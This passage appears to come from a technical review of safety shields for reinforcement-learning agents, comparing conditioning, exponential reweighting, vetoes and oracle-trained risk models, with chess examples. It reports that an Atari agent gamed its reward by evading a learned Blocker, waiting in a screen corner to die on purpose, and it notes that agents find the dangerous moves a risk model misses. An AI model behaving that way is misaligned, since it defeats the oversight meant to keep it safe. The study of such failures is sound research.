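ProbLog treats the sensor readings as independent facts, each either true or false. Every combination of true and false facts is a *possible world*, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. For instance, the world with obstacles in front and on the right but none on the left has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The probability of a crash is the total probability of the worlds in which the rules produce one. For acceleration, this reduces to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so accelerating is safe with probability 0.28.

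| Move | Base policy | Probability of being safe | Shielded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The average safety rises from 0.592 to 0.763, which still leaves a 24% chance of a crash, far too high for a real car. The program also rates doing nothing as perfectly safe, even if the car is rolling towards a red light, because none of the three rules covers that case. A soft shield can't account for a danger its rules leave out, just as a hard shield can't account for an event missing from its abstraction.

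This method uses information that a hard shield has to discard. In another example from Yang and colleagues, an agent on a grid has sensors that report a 0.6 probability of fire in one neighbouring cell, 0.4 in a second, and 0.1 in each of the other two. A hard shield that accepts only yes or no rounds these readings to one fire and three clear cells, so it treats the cell with a 40% chance of fire the same as the cells with 10%. If the base policy gives both moves equal probability, conditioning gives a move into the 40% cell two-thirds of the weight of a move into a 10% cell, because their chances of being clear are 0.6 and 0.9.

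"Safe" can mean any condition the rules can express. Chatterji and Acar wrote a shield for the stag hunt, a game in which two players gain most by cooperating. In this shield, a move is less safe the further the agent's past play has strayed from a chosen equilibrium. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning*, by Debot, Venturato and colleagues, provides code for applying such shields in the dungeon game MiniHack.

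A probabilistic logic shield needs only the rules and the sensors, not a full model of the environment. The tradeoff is that it usually looks only one step ahead. Exact inference in probabilistic logic programs is hard in general, so ProbLog compiles the program once into a circuit of sums and products. Each query then takes time proportional to the circuit's size. In a version of Pacman, the circuit for one step had a size of 116 and took 0.01 seconds to evaluate, while the circuit for four steps had a size of 373,676 and took 27 seconds.

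A shield that looks only one step ahead can miss later danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of accelerating towards a green light, which may be safe now but leave too little room to stop when the light turns red. The paper applies the conditioning formula to *options*, which are fixed routines of several moves, such as driving to the next crossing. An option's safety is the expected product of the safety of its steps, so a routine of ten steps that are each 98% safe has a safety of 0.98^10, or about 0.82.

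Calculating that product directly would require a model of how the environment responds, so Ascari and colleagues train a network to estimate it from experience. After each observed step, they move the network's estimate towards the safety of that step multiplied by the estimated safety of the rest of the option. They prove that the underlying equation has a single solution if every option ends within a fixed number of steps. The estimate covers only the steps within the option, so it leaves out any danger just beyond the crossing.

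### The exponential rule

Conditioning cannot be made stricter, so a designer who finds 0.279 too high needs a rule with adjustable strength. The designer can get one by stating what the shield should achieve. It should lower the risk while staying close to the base policy, which contains knowledge about good moves that the risk estimates lack. If the shield only minimized risk, the agent would always play E, even if E were otherwise a poor move.

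A common measure of closeness is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For a new policy π′ and the base policy π it is

KL(π′‖π) = Σ π′(a) ln(π′(a) / π(a)).

It is zero when the two policies are equal, and it grows as π′ puts more probability on moves that π considers unlikely. The shield then has to find the π′ that minimises

Σ π′(a) risk(a) + (1/λ) KL(π′‖π),

where λ is a positive number that the designer chooses. The solution is the exponential rule:

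π*(a) = π(a) exp(−λ · risk(a)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π(a) exp(−λ · risk(a)) over all moves.

The proof takes a few lines, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact version for rewards instead of risks. Multiply the quantity to be minimised by λ. Since λ · risk(a) equals −ln exp(−λ · risk(a)), the two terms merge into a single sum:

Σ π′(a) ln( π′(a) / [π(a) exp(−λ · risk(a))] ).

The expression in square brackets is Z · π*(a), so the sum equals KL(π′‖π*) − ln Z. Z doesn't depend on π′. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are equal, so the minimum is at π′ = π*.

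The same formula appears in the training of language models. Models are often trained to earn a high reward, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) study this method in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The optimum is the original distribution times exp(reward/β), where β corresponds to 1/λ. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the output with the highest reward, just as a shield that counted only risk would always play E.

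Korbak and colleagues also show that if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that an output is acceptable, and β is 1, the exponential equals that probability and the rule becomes Bayes' rule, conditioning on the output being acceptable. Each shield rule multiplies a move's probability by exp(−penalty). For conditioning, the penalty is −ln(1 − risk), which is 0.92 for move A. For the exponential rule with λ = 5, it is 5 × risk, which is 3 for move A. For a veto, it is zero for permitted moves and infinite for forbidden ones.

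The number λ sets how much change in the policy to accept for a given reduction in risk. At λ = 0 the shield does nothing. Expected risk falls as λ grows, because its derivative with respect to λ is minus the variance of risk under the shielded policy at that λ. At λ = 50, move E has about 95% of the probability. If one move is riskier than another by an amount d, the shield multiplies its odds against the safer move by exp(−λd). With λ = 5, a risk difference of 0.14 halves the odds, and move A goes from 2.7 times as likely as C to about a fifth as likely.

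A chess experiment with a similar trade-off suggests how the strength of the pull towards the original policy affects play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from Maia1900, a network that imitates players rated between 1900 and 1999 on Lichess. It adds a search that favours moves with a better expected result but keeps the policy near Maia1900's. The network alone predicted 53.2% of such players' moves. With the search, accuracy rose to 54.3% at a moderate setting and fell to 52.4% at the weakest pull towards Maia1900. Most settings tested also made the program stronger. The search optimised results, not safety, so the experiment doesn't test a shield, but it shows that a limited departure from an imitating policy can make it a better imitation.

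Their search implicitly measures the divergence in the other direction, KL(π‖π′). Miłosz and colleagues note that methods that keep a policy near its reference usually put the new policy first, as here. The order matters for vetoes. With the new policy first, forbidding A and D gives a divergence of ln 2, or 0.693. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because π′ gives zero probability to moves that π sometimes plays. A shield that minimised this divergence would never rule out such a move completely.

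### What each rule gives up

| Move | Risk | Base policy | Conditioning | Exponential, λ = 5 | Veto above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.400 | 0.247 | 0.070 | 0 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.370 | 0.389 | 0.600 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.150 | 0.208 | 0.320 | 0.300 |
| D | 0.35 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.061 | 0 |
| E | 0.02 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.159 | 0.100 |
| Expected risk | | 0.351 | 0.279 | 0.177 | 0.152 |
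| Divergence from base policy | | 0 | 0.057 | 0.377 | 0.693 |

Conditioning changes the policy least, but it also reduces risk the least, and the agent still plays the most dangerous move a quarter of the time. The exponential rule cuts that to 7%, but it also triples the probability of E, which the base policy ranked lowest of the five moves. If that ranking is correct, the agent will play worse chess. The veto has the lowest expected risk, but the agent can never play A or D, even if one of them is a winning sacrifice.

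The choice of λ = 5 was arbitrary and makes the veto look slightly better by comparison. With λ at about 6.4, the exponential rule matches the veto's expected risk of 0.152 with a divergence of only 0.51. It leaves A and D with probabilities of about 4% and 5% and favours C and E over B. The veto leaves B twice as likely as C, as in the base policy, even though B is twice as risky, because it doesn't adjust for differences in risk among the moves it permits.

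A veto is also sensitive to small errors near its threshold. If the estimate for D fell from 0.35 to 0.29, the veto would raise D's probability from zero to 17%. The exponential rule with λ = 5 would raise it from 6% to 8%. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, prefer a soft shield partly for this reason. Their agent has a budget for the total cost of an episode, and a learned model predicts the future cost of each move. The shield multiplies a move's probability by exp(−overrun), where the overrun is how far the predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget. Moves within the budget keep their full weight, and no move's probability drops to zero.

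Kwon and colleagues also tested a hard version, which needs a special rule for states where every candidate exceeds the budget. In those states, it plays the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. The hard and soft versions performed similarly in most of their environments.

Conditioning and the exponential rule respond differently in very dangerous positions. The exponential rule depends on the difference in risk between moves, so it treats a choice between risks of 98% and 99% like a choice between 1% and 2%. With λ = 5, it lowers the odds of the riskier move by about 5% in both cases. Conditioning depends on the ratio of the moves' chances of turning out well. When the risks are 98% and 99%, the safer move is twice as likely to turn out well, so conditioning halves the odds of the riskier one. When they are 1% and 2%, it hardly changes the odds. Conditioning also gives zero probability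 to a move that is certain to fail, whereas the exponential rule multiplies that move's probability by exp(−λ).

Neither rule does much to reduce small risks. Suppose the agent chooses between two equally attractive moves with risks of 0.1% and 2%. Conditioning lowers the probability of choosing the riskier move from 50% to 49.5%. Over 40 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster is about 34% with or without conditioning. A veto on moves with a risk above 1% would reduce it to about 4%. The exponential rule would need a λ of about 120 to make the riskier move ten times less likely than the safer one. At that setting, it would override the base policy almost completely wherever risks differ by more than a few percentage points.

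## How can an oracle teach a shield which moves are dangerous?

Soft reweighting and learned vetoes both assume the risk of each move is known. For the self-driving car, three hand-written rules and a few sensors were enough to calculate that risk. Nobody has found a short list of rules that identifies chess blunders, so a designer has to train a risk model on examples that an oracle has labelled.

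The agent first plays, often badly, while the designer records each state s and the move a that the agent chose. The oracle labels each pair with y = 1 if the move was unsafe and y = 0 if it was safe. The risk model r(s, a) then trains on the pairs by minimising the binary cross-entropy

−[y ln r(s, a) + (1 − y) ln(1 − r(s, a))].

The model's penalty is 0.7 if it gives an unsafe move a 50% chance of being unsafe and 4.6 if it gives the move a 1% chance, so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Once the model predicts well on moves it did not train on, the designer puts it into the shield and disconnects the oracle.

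Ideally, an output of 0.3 from the risk model means that Stockfish would label as unsafe about 30% of the moves that look like this one. It doesn't mean that the move goes wrong three times in ten, since Stockfish labels a given move either safe or unsafe. The risk model doesn't search ahead as Stockfish does, so it can't tell some safe moves from unsafe ones that look similar.

### Choosing an oracle

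| Oracle | Accuracy | Cost | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endgame tablebase | Exact | A quick lookup, once the table exists | Chess positions with up to seven pieces |
| Chess engine | Very strong but fallible | Milliseconds to seconds per move | Any chess position |
| Model checker | Exact for the model it receives | Up to hours of computation in advance | Every state in the model |
| Human overseer | Varies with skill and attention | About a second per judgement at best | Anything a person can recognise in time |

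An endgame tablebase stores the result of every position with few enough pieces, assuming perfect play by both sides. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) used tablebases to label moves from human games, and counted a move as an error if and only if it worsened that result, for example from a win to a draw. This label needs no threshold and is never wrong. Even the world's best players make errors in these endgames, so even their games provide errors to learn from. But most of a game is played with more pieces on the board, where nobody can compute the result of perfect play.

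Engines cover the rest of the game. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings from a computer chess list of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned by self-play. An engine labelling billions of moves gets far less time for each than in a rated game. Stockfish reached a Lichess rating of 2713 when Ruoss and colleagues gave it 50 milliseconds per move, and 2940 when it could divide about the same total time freely among the moves. Labelling every move makes the engine spend time on moves it would otherwise dismiss at once.

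But weaker labels did little harm to the networks trained on them. When Ruoss and colleagues gave Stockfish up to ten times as long per label, the resulting networks still solved between 83% and 86% of the puzzles, with no consistent improvement.

A model checker adds no errors of its own, but its answers can be wrong where its model is inaccurate, as with the approximate model of the ghosts in PAC-MAN. A human overseer can judge situations that nobody has modelled. Oversight takes a lot of human time, however, so two early projects tried to replace the overseer with a classifier.

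### SafeDAgger: predicting when the learner will depart from the expert

DAgger has an expert label every state that the learner visits. This exhausts human drivers, who also steer poorly when the car doesn't respond to them. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second network, the *safety policy*, to decide when the expert is needed. It predicts from the camera image whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold. They set the threshold at a squared difference of 0.0025, which is a difference of 0.05 on a steering scale from −1 to 1. This classified about a fifth of the initial training examples as unsafe.

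In each round of SafeDAgger, the learner drives as long as the safety policy predicts that it will agree with the expert, and the expert takes over when it doesn't. SafeDAgger adds only the states flagged as unsafe to the training set, with the expert's steering as the label. It then retrains both the learner and the safety policy on the enlarged set.

Zhang and Cho tested this in a racing simulator. The expert was a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal state, while the learner had only camera images. After plain imitation learning, the learner couldn't drive reliably alone, but it drove perfectly on three new tracks when the safety policy could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7.1% of the time on empty roads and 10.8% in traffic. After three rounds of SafeDAgger, the learner drove perfectly without help. Ordinary DAgger improved more slowly with the same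 number of training examples, drawn at random from a much larger pool, so the examples that the safety policy selected were evidently more useful.

The safety policy's labels record disagreement, which is not quite the same as danger. Taking a slightly different line on a wide, empty road can count as unsafe. Failing to brake behind another car counts as safe if the steering matches, because the measure ignores braking. States that the safety policy wrongly judges safe also receive no label, so later rounds cannot directly correct the mistake.

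The safety policy evaluates only the move the learner is about to make, so it can't compare alternatives. Zhang and Cho suggested extending it to take both a state and a move as input. Rajendran and colleagues later built a blunder predictor for chess that takes the same two inputs.

### Trial without Error: learning from a human's vetoes

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues asked whether an agent could learn a task without a single catastrophe. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down Atari game. Whenever the agent chose a catastrophic move, the person blocked it, a safe move replaced it, and the agent received a penalty. A network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these vetoes and screened the agent's moves at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

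Atari games have no real catastrophes, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. Without oversight, the agent caused more than 10,000 of them in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Outcome with human and Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
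| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

In all three games, the agent could still avoid the catastrophe at the last moment, so the overseer needed no skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to label, because the decisive error often comes hundreds of frames earlier.

The Pong Blocker worked on agents it had not been trained on, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Penalties alone worked less well than blocking, and agents that received only a large penalty never stopped causing catastrophes in any of the games. In Pong, Saunders and colleagues traced this to forgetting. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic move kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten.

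A learned shield failed in the game Road Runner, where an agent can earn more by dying at the right moment and replaying part of Level 1 than by moving on to Level 2. An early Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The Blocker presumably failed because the agent's position in the corner looked unlike its training examples.

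The researchers spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. After they retrained the Blocker, the death rate fell by a factor of 20, to one death per 10,000 frames, which was still far from the goal of zero.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out how much human time the method needs:

human time = time per label × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training.

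In Pong, this was 0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per catastrophe × 120 catastrophes, or about 4.4 hours. The figure is low because a new agent often enters the forbidden zone. Once the agent had learned to avoid it, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Learning an agent's remaining mistakes from observation therefore takes longer as the agent improves.

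Later systems therefore try to use human attention more selectively. *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robots learning in the real world, reviews earlier methods, including HG-DAgger, in which the human supervisor decides when to take over, and ThriftyDAgger, which decides based on how novel and risky the state is. Most of these systems still need a person to watch. The paper's own method instead trains an intervention agent alongside the robot's policy to decide when to step in, what to do and when to hand back control, with a human as a backstop.

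### What the label counts as dangerous

A risk model learns the definition of danger used in its labels. For example, a 100-centipawn rule treats the first two chess moves below alike, even though one reduces the winning percentage much more than the other under Lichess's formula.

| Score before | Score after | Centipawns lost | Winning percentage before | Winning percentage after | Points lost |
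|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 100 | 54.6 | 45.4 | 9.2 |
| +9 | +8 | 100 | 96.5 | 95.0 | 1.5 |
| +9 | +5 | 400 | 96.5 | 86.3 | 10.2 |

If a move must lose 10 percentage points to count as a blunder, only the last of these moves qualifies. Under the centipawn rule all three do, and a shield trained on that rule learns to steer the agent away from many harmless moves in won positions, such as a queen exchange that lowers the score by a pawn but leaves an easily won ending.

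Winning percentages have the opposite problem, because they hardly distinguish between winning moves. Ruoss and colleagues divided the percentages into 128 equal bins, and the top bin held every forced mate and every score above roughly +13 pawns. In one game, their network had a mate in three and a mate in five available, and it played the slower one. The network doesn't remember its plan, so it can switch between winning lines, making moves that a shield would pass as safe, until it makes a mistake or the game is drawn.

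Centipawn labels also need a convention for extreme scores. In the Chalmers University of Technology master's thesis *Sample Efficient Game Strategy Through Active Demonstrations*, Rajamäe (2026) capped scores at ten pawns in either direction and gave forced mates the same value as the cap. With this cap, a fall from +20 to +11 counts as no loss.

A yes-or-no label also discards the size of the mistake. Suppose the risk model gives one move a 60% chance of losing slightly more than a pawn and another a 30% chance of allowing mate. Both soft rules from the previous section would treat the first as more dangerous. A network that predicts the value of every move, like those of Ruoss and colleagues, avoids this problem. The shield can estimate the size of a mistake by subtracting the move's predicted value from the best move's, and the designer can change the threshold for a blunder without retraining.

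### Rare mistakes and calibration

If only one move in 20 is a blunder, a model that calls every move safe is right 95% of the time but never catches a blunder. Designers therefore often balance the training data. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* describes a network trained to predict whether a human player was about to blunder. Its training set contained 182 million blunders and a random sample of 272 million other moves, so 40% of the examples were blunders. Rajendran and colleagues train their blunder predictor on blunders paired with the engine's corrections, so about half of its examples are blunders.

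Balancing helps the model learn what blunders look like, but it inflates the predicted risks. A model is *calibrated* if the oracle condemns about 30% of the moves that the model rates at 30%, and likewise for every other value. Suppose training keeps every blunder but only a fraction k of the safe moves. The odds of a blunder in the training set are then 1/k times the real odds, and to correct a prediction r one has to compute

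real odds = k · r / (1 − r).

If one move in 20 is a blunder, there are 19 safe moves for each blunder. Reducing those 19 to 1.5, as in the human-error study, gives k = 1.5/19, or about 0.08. An output of 0.5 then corresponds to a real risk of about 7%, and an output of 0.3 to about 3%. A designer who sets the risk threshold at 0.3 without this correction builds a much stricter shield than intended.

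The distortion does not affect a shield that picks the least risky of a few candidates, because it leaves their order unchanged. It does affect conditioning and the exponential rule, which use the predicted risks themselves. The AUC, a common measure of model quality, does not reveal the distortion. It is the probability that the model rates a random blunder as riskier than a random safe move, so it also depends only on order. To check calibration, the designer has to take moves at their natural frequency, group them by predicted risk, and count how many in each group the oracle labels as blunders.

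Saunders and colleagues aimed to set the Blocker's threshold low enough that it missed no catastrophe in their data, even if it blocked many harmless moves. They suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it until the agent can learn the task. They did not rely on the Blocker's output as a probability, so this method works for a veto but doesn't give a soft shield a graded estimate of each move's danger.

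In chess, using an engine to find examples of rare mistakes is better than waiting for the agent to make them. The engine can label every legal move in a position, including moves nobody would play, most of which are bad. By contrast, a human overseeing a real car can't have it try every possible swerve.

### Moves unlike those in the training set

A risk model is also subject to distribution shift, because the agent reaches new states and proposes new moves as it learns, and the shield itself changes which states the agent visits. Saunders and colleagues suggest further periods of human oversight when this happens, an approach similar to DAgger.

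A risk model's average accuracy can be misleading because the agent doesn't pick moves at random. Suppose a position has 20 dangerous moves and the model independently mistakes each one for safe with probability 2%. The model will then miss at least one dangerous move in 1 − 0.98^20, or about a third, of such positions. An agent that gains from dangerous moves will tend to find the ones the model misses, as the Road Runner agent did by trial and error, and an opponent can look for them deliberately.

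Chess also shows how much worse a network can play when the setting changes. Ruoss and colleagues tested their smallest network, with 9 million parameters, on Fischer random chess, which has the usual rules but shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces. Its rating against other programs was 1539, compared with 2054 in ordinary chess. The network had never trained on these positions, although Stockfish could have labelled them too.

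### How much of an engine's judgement can a network absorb?

Ruoss and colleagues ran the largest test covered here of whether a network can replace its oracle. They trained value-predicting networks of three sizes on ChessBench, a dataset of Stockfish labels, and entered them in a tournament with Stockfish itself.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
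| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest network comes close to its teacher on puzzles, and memorization can't explain this because fewer than 2% of the puzzle positions appeared in its training data. But its rating is still about 400 points lower than its teacher's, and doubling the number of parameters from 136 million gained only 40 points. Strong players who reviewed its games found that when it lost to other programs, it was usually because of a single tactical blunder, the kind of move a shield should catch. In one game, it captured a pawn with its bishop and then lost the bishop to a simple pawn advance.

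A shield also has to judge moves other than the best one. In smaller-scale experiments, Ruoss and colleagues scored how closely the network's ranking of all legal moves matched Stockfish's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The highest score was only about 0.26. Part of the disagreement is harmless because many legal moves are almost equally good or equally hopeless, but a network can often find the best move while ranking the rest poorly.

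Newer work suggests that a network's design matters as well as its size. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a network that treats the 64 squares as separate inputs and adapts the links between them to the position, so that a rook's square can connect strongly to the squares a rook's move away. They built it into Leela Chess Zero, training it on the engine's own games with its search results as the targets. The new design added more than 100 rating points to the engine, which later beat Stockfish in major computer tournaments. But Leela still searches when it plays, so this gain doesn't show how far the network alone could replace an oracle.

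*CHSM8* (2026) gives a more recent comparison of play with and without an engine. It rates the three ChessBench networks, in order of size, at 2403, 2584 and 2505, based on games against a weakened Stockfish. Matilda, a program that uses Stockfish to re-rank candidate moves from a network trained to imitate humans, reached 3009. These ratings are on a different scale from the tournament's, but the gap between Matilda and the best ChessBench network is again about 400 points.

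### Expert advice that changed little

Querying an oracle more often doesn't necessarily make an agent safer or stronger. For the Chalmers thesis, Rajamäe trained chess agents by self-play with a variant of AlphaZero and let some of them query Stockfish for a move when they were uncertain. The agent's search tries out many continuations of each move. If the estimated results after its preferred move varied more than they had in about 95% of recent positions, the agent queried Stockfish and played the move it returned.

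One agent learned directly from these answers. When Stockfish's move differed from the one the agent's search preferred, the training target gave both moves equal probability. A second agent used a separate network that learned to tell Stockfish's moves from the agent's own and nudged the search towards Stockfish's. These two agents each made about 1.2 million queries, in addition to the 20.5 million self-play positions that they and a baseline agent each received. At ten seconds per answer, a human expert would have needed about 139 days without a break to answer one agent's queries.

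The first agent won between 65.5% and 70% of its games against the baseline, and the second won 75% to 78% with its extra network switched on. The advantage disappeared against other programs on Lichess, where the agents were rated 1187 and 1198 and the baseline 1195, each with a margin of about 45 points. Training took 70% to 90% longer. The baseline received no extra self-play to match the queries, so even the head-to-head advantage may come partly from the additional data.

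Rajamäe attributes the weak result to where the advice entered the system. Stockfish's answers improved the agent's first guess about which moves to consider, but in uncertain positions the agent's own estimates of the outcome dominated the final choice. In the most uncertain 5% of positions, the first agent's moves lost an average of 210 centipawns, compared with 202 for the baseline. Its first guess, played without any search, would have lost 183. In the less uncertain half of positions, the advice helped, and the average loss was 50 centipawns compared with the baseline's 68.

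The agents were better at choosing when to ask Stockfish than at using its answers. The first agent lost about twice as much per move in its most uncertain positions as in the rest, and the other agents showed a similar pattern. A designer with a limited number of queries could therefore use uncertainty to choose which moves an oracle should label for a risk model. That model could then veto or reweight the move that the search finally prefers, the point at which Stockfish's advice had lost its influence. Rajamäe did not test such a shield.

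## What did oracle-guided soft shielding achieve in chess?

Rajendran and colleagues tested Oracle-Guided Soft Shielding (OGSS), a shield that acts on the agent's final choice of move. It combines a learned model that predicts which move a strong player would make with another that predicts whether a move is a blunder. Stockfish supplied the blunder labels but takes no part in the agent's decisions during play. In games against Stockfish, the best version of the agent blundered on 24.1% of its moves, compared with 26.3% for an agent that always played the move it ranked highest.

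### The two predictors

The move predictor is an imitation learner, and its output for each move serves as the agent's confidence in that move. It trained on 10,000 Lichess games that one side won and then on 5,000 games against Stockfish. This is very little data for chess. Each of the Maia networks in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, which imitate human players of a given strength, trained on 12 million games. Rajendran and colleagues count the small sample as an advantage over reinforcement learning, which needs hundreds of thousands of games. With so little training, the predictor also still makes many blunders that a shield could catch.

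The blunder predictor estimates the probability that a given move in a given position is a blunder. Its training data paired each blunder, labeled unsafe, with the move Stockfish preferred in the same position, labeled safe.

Because every position appears with both labels, the position alone doesn't predict the label, and the model has to learn from the move. By contrast, the blunder network in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* received the position, sometimes with facts such as the players' ratings and remaining time, but not the move. It can therefore identify difficult positions but can't help an agent choose between two moves.

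However, the pairs contain only blunders and an engine's top choices. Many of the moves an agent considers are neither, such as a passive rook move that loses 30 centipawns. The predictor has few examples of such moves, so it may rate them by how much they resemble Stockfish's choices.

The predicted risks are probably too high as well, because half of the training examples are blunders. If a quarter of the moves in play are blunders, a predicted risk of 30% falls to 12.5% after correcting for the balanced training data. This figure is approximate because the correction assumes that the safe examples are a random sample of safe moves.

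### Three rules for choosing a move

Rajendran and colleagues tried three ways of combining π(a), the agent's confidence in move a, with r(a), the predicted probability that a is a blunder.

The *threshold rule*, called action elimination in the paper, plays the move with the highest π(a) among those with r(a) ≤ 0.3. If no move meets this limit, it plays the move with the highest π(a) overall.

The *weighted sum* plays the move with the highest score

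U(a) = α · π(a) + (1 − α) · (1 − r(a)),

where α is a number between 0 and 1. A high α favours confidence and a low α favours safety. The main results use α = 0.6, at which 10 percentage points of confidence make up for 15 points of risk.

The *top-K rule* takes the K moves with the highest π(a) and plays the one with the lowest r(a). It uses the move predictor only to make a short list, which move predictors do well, as *Otter* illustrates. For players rated below 1100, whose moves are hard to predict exactly, the move played was among the model's first five guesses 86% of the time.

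The table applies the three rules to the five-move example used earlier for the reweighting rules.

| Move | Confidence | Risk | Passes the threshold of 0.3 | Weighted sum, α = 0.6 | Among the top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.60 | No | 0.400 | Yes |
| B | 0.30 | 0.20 | Yes | 0.500 | Yes |
| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | Yes | 0.450 | Yes |
| D | 0.10 | 0.35 | No | 0.320 | No |
| E | 0.05 | 0.02 | Yes | 0.422 | No |

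The threshold rule and the weighted sum both play B, and the top-3 rule plays C.

Despite the system's name, each of these rules picks a single move rather than reweighting the policy's probabilities. The weighted sum comes closest to a soft shield, because a risky move can still be chosen if the agent is confident enough in it. In the example, A is chosen once α exceeds 0.8. The threshold rule is a veto, but it can let some risky moves through.

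The veto offers no protection when every move exceeds the risk threshold. Suppose every move in the example were 30 percentage points riskier, so that the risks ran from 0.32 for E to 0.90 for A. No move would pass the threshold, and the fallback would play A, the most dangerous move. If the estimate for E then fell from 0.32 to 0.29, E would pass and the agent would play it. A three-point change in one estimate would thus cut the risk of the move played from 90% to 29%.

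The fallback has some justification, because if the predictor rejects every move, the game may already be lost, or the position may be so unusual that the predictor is unreliable. An obvious alternative is to choose the move with the lowest predicted risk. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this with insulin doses for simulated patients in *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*. Their controller applies the same kind of threshold to a learned risk estimate and, when no dose passes, gives the one with the lowest predicted risk. In the riskier version of the example, this rule would play E.

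Their controller also takes account of risk among the permitted options, which the chess rule ignores. It has several estimates of how good each dose is, and scores the dose as

(1 − r) · (highest estimate) + r · (lowest estimate),

so a riskier dose gets a more pessimistic score. The controller kept the simulated adults' blood glucose in the target range 82.0% of the time, more than any of the methods that Liu and colleagues compared it with. That result covers the whole controller, so it doesn't show how much the fallback contributed.

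### A compromise the weighted sum can't reach

In the five-move example, the weighted sum doesn't choose move C at any value of α, even though C is a sensible compromise, with half the risk of B and three times the confidence of E.

A, B, C and E are *efficient*, which means that no other move is better on one count and at least as good on the other. D isn't, because B and C both offer more confidence at less risk. If both weights are positive, a weighted sum always picks an efficient move. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* gives the proof. If some other move were better on one count and no worse on the other, its weighted sum would be higher, so the first move would not have been picked.

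The converse fails. For C to win, it has to beat both B and E:

- C beats B if (1 − α) × 0.10 > α × 0.15, which means α < 0.40.
- C beats E if α × 0.10 > (1 − α) × 0.08, which means α > 0.44.

No α satisfies both conditions. An agent that played B 40% of the time and E 60% would have an average confidence of 0.15, the same as C's, and an average risk of 0.092, slightly below C's 0.10. Its average score would therefore be higher than C's at every α below 1. Since that score is a weighted average of B's and E's scores, at least one of those two moves must also score higher than C. At α = 1 only confidence counts, so A scores highest.

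On a graph of confidence against risk, C lies just on the wrong side of the straight line from B to E. *ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on an interface for problems with several conflicting goals, calls such choices *unsupported*. A weighted sum can miss them when the options are separate items, such as chess moves, rather than a continuous range. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023) credits Koski (1985) and Das and Dennis (1997) with identifying this limitation.

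The other two rules can reach C, as the settings that lead to each move show.

| Rule | A | B | C | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, α | Above 0.80 | 0.42 to 0.80 | Never | Below 0.42 |
| Threshold on risk | 0.60 or more | 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Top K | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 or 4 | K = 5 |

The threshold rule is an example of the *ε-constraint method* from optimisation, which maximises one quantity while keeping another within a limit. It can select any efficient move if the designer sets the limit to that move's risk. The top-K rule can also select any efficient move. For example, if an efficient move ranks third in confidence, both moves above it must be riskier, so the rule selects it when K = 3.

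With the fallback, however, the agent plays A again if the threshold is below 0.02. The most cautious setting leads to the riskiest move because no move passes the limit, so the agent plays its favourite.

One option for a designer who prefers a single score to a cut-off is to change the scale. The exponential rule multiplies π(a) by exp(−λ · r(a)), which is equivalent to adding −λ · r(a) to ln π(a). On this logarithmic scale, C is no longer on the wrong side of the line, and it becomes the most probable of the five moves for λ between about 6.9 and 13.7. With other numbers, the exponential rule could also skip an efficient move.

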